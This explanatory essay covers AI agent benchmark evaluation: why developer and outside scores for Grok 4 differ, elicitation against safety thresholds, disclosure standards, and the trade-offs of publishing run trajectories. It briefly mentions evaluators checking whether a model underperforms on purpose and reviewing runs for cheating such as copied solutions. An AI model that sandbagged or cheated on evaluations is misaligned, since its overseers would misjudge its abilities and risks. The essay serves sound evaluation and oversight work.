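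Even with the lower xAI figure, the gap is 13.4 points, which is too large to be explained by chance alone. If both scores come from one run on all 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is at most about 3 points. Extra memory, a favourable selection of tasks and the best of five runs would together account for about 6.5 points. These estimates come from other models and could be wrong for Grok 4, but they suggest that most of the gap comes from the scaffold, the budget or the grader.

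The two scores aren't enough to separate those three. If xAI's scaffold used five times as many tokens, a buyer with a small budget might see none of the gain. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, also notes that readers can't tell a better method from extra spending unless budgets are matched.

The two scores indicate that Grok 4 can probably solve over 70% of these tasks in a favourable set-up, so the outside score of 58.6% is a poor estimate of its limit. They don't support a ranking against other companies' models. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 73%, which is about level with xAI's figure for Grok 4 but 14 points above the outside one. Only a comparison of the two models on a fixed scaffold could show which gap is closer to the truth.

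Good documentation from only one evaluator isn't enough to explain why two scores differ. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI got 55%, plus or minus 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI publishes its task definition and logs, but it still can't tell which setting caused the difference because evaluators often don't report their prompt and temperature.

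### Risk thresholds and rankings

Some safety policies set a threshold of ability at which a developer must take further precautions. To show that a model is below the threshold, an evaluator needs strong *elicitation*, a serious effort to get the model to perform as well as it can. If the evaluator uses a poor scaffold or a tight budget, a dangerous model may look harmless. Giving one model more help than another matters less, because the evaluator is comparing each model with the threshold rather than with other models.

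Elicitation depends partly on the access a developer gives the evaluator. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex scaffold. An evaluator also has to consider whether the model is underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped it conclude that this was unlikely. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

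The top of the uncertainty range matters more than the estimate itself for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it judged to be a low-risk improvement, was 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range that ended at 5 hours and 50 minutes. If a policy set its threshold at eight hours, the whole range would be below it. If the threshold were four hours, the estimate would still be below it, but METR could not have ruled out that the model had crossed it.

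A ranking needs equal conditions instead. One report can serve both purposes if it gives two results for each model, as in this invented example with a risk threshold of 60%:

| Model | Common scaffold and budget | Best set-up found for the model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 62% |
| B | 46% | 51% |

Model B scores higher under equal conditions (first column), but only model A crosses the threshold (second column). Someone who saw only the first column would miss the risk from A. The second column alone might suggest that A is the better model, but the evaluator may have put more work into A's set-up. The report should therefore state how much work went into each model's set-up.

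The figures in the second column should come from set-ups chosen using practice tasks, as METR's do. A safety evaluator may still want to publish the highest of several test scores as a warning, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed danger. That score should be clearly labelled.

Evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, even with strong elicitation and extensive access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's assessment of its models as of 15 July 2026. METR had a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold about the pace of AI research depends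 on evidence that people can interpret differently, and a benchmark score is only part of that evidence.

### Checklists for disclosure

Agent papers often leave out details that readers need. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) gave agent papers an average disclosure score of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for papers on older kinds of benchmarks. Part of the gap arises because agent papers also had to describe a scaffold, which the older benchmarks don't have. But agent papers also scored lower on disclosing costs. The audit found no false statements, and every zero was an omission. Because peer reviewers can't recover settings that were never recorded, it recommends that the evaluation harness record them automatically.

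Yunbei Zhang and colleagues propose a disclosure standard for scaffolds. Their table of scaffold effects divides the software into six layers: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability and verification. This helps readers find the likely cause of a difference in scores. For the two Grok 4 scores, they list changes in tools, context and observability, but not in verification. To explain the gap, a reader could start with how each scaffold selects the information it gives the model.

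Recording the scaffold's release is not always enough, because some scaffolds change their own settings during a run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore proposes recording the release and the run separately, and listing which model filled each role if the run used several models. Triframe, for example, has an adviser, actors and raters. An evaluator who gave the raters a stronger model than the actors would be testing the two models together.

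*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that remains useful when some fields are empty. This makes it easier to adopt than a long form that must be completed in full, but an evaluator could leave out the fields that make a score look bad. For claims about dangerous abilities, it is reasonable to require more complete reporting. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a template by McCaslin and colleagues (2025) for evaluations of these abilities, which lets outsiders check whether a report contains enough detail to judge how rigorous the work was.

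A checklist can't replace the trajectories. An evaluator may honestly report "cheating checked" without having noticed that half the successes came from a copied solution. With the trajectories, other people can repeat the check, apply a different rule for cheating, or discover that a tool never worked.

### The costs of publishing trajectories

A trajectory usually contains the task's instructions and, if the agent succeeded, a solution. Once the trajectory is on the open web, developers may train on it, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI tries to prevent this by requiring visitors to solve a CAPTCHA before they can see its logs. For FrontierMath, its very hard mathematics benchmark, it shows the model's work on only 10 public questions. METR keeps some tasks private and, when it tests an open model, looks for a hosting service that doesn't retain data.

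Scores for individual runs are much safer to publish than trajectories, and they are very useful to others. ErnestScribbler's re-analysis relied on METR's data. Stanford AIMS Lab's online database *RE-Bench* used METR's released run logs to list the results of 37 models on seven machine-learning research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 97% success rate in that database, so the tasks can hardly distinguish between stronger models.

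Run scores aren't enough to answer some questions. ErnestScribbler wanted to know whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time, and had to ask METR for more data. Readers also can't check for cheating from pass/fail scores alone. A reasonable compromise is to publish every run's score and a sample of trajectories from tasks that are already public, and to share the remaining trajectories only with auditors who agree to keep them secret.

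Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, because a full description of a scaffold would help competitors copy it. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* mentions this obstacle and reports finding no rule that specifically requires the common record it proposes. A company could instead share the scaffold confidentially with an outside evaluator, as OpenAI did with its Codex guide. The evaluator could then run a competitor's model in it and publish the scores but not the code.

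Confidential access also restricts what evaluators can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted evidence. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they can tell where they are relying on it.

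Thorough tests also take a lot of time and money. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, because runs break and people have to review suspected cheating. About 1,000 runs with a limit of 8 million tokens each could use up to 8 billion tokens. Outside evaluators may need help paying for this, and the companies they evaluate are an obvious source. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai, SpaceX AI and the Laude Institute support the leaderboard experiments for Terminal-Bench 4.0, which ranks some of these companies' models. Terminal-Bench discloses the grants and handles its task corrections in public, so outsiders can at least check whether a change to the benchmark favoured a sponsor.
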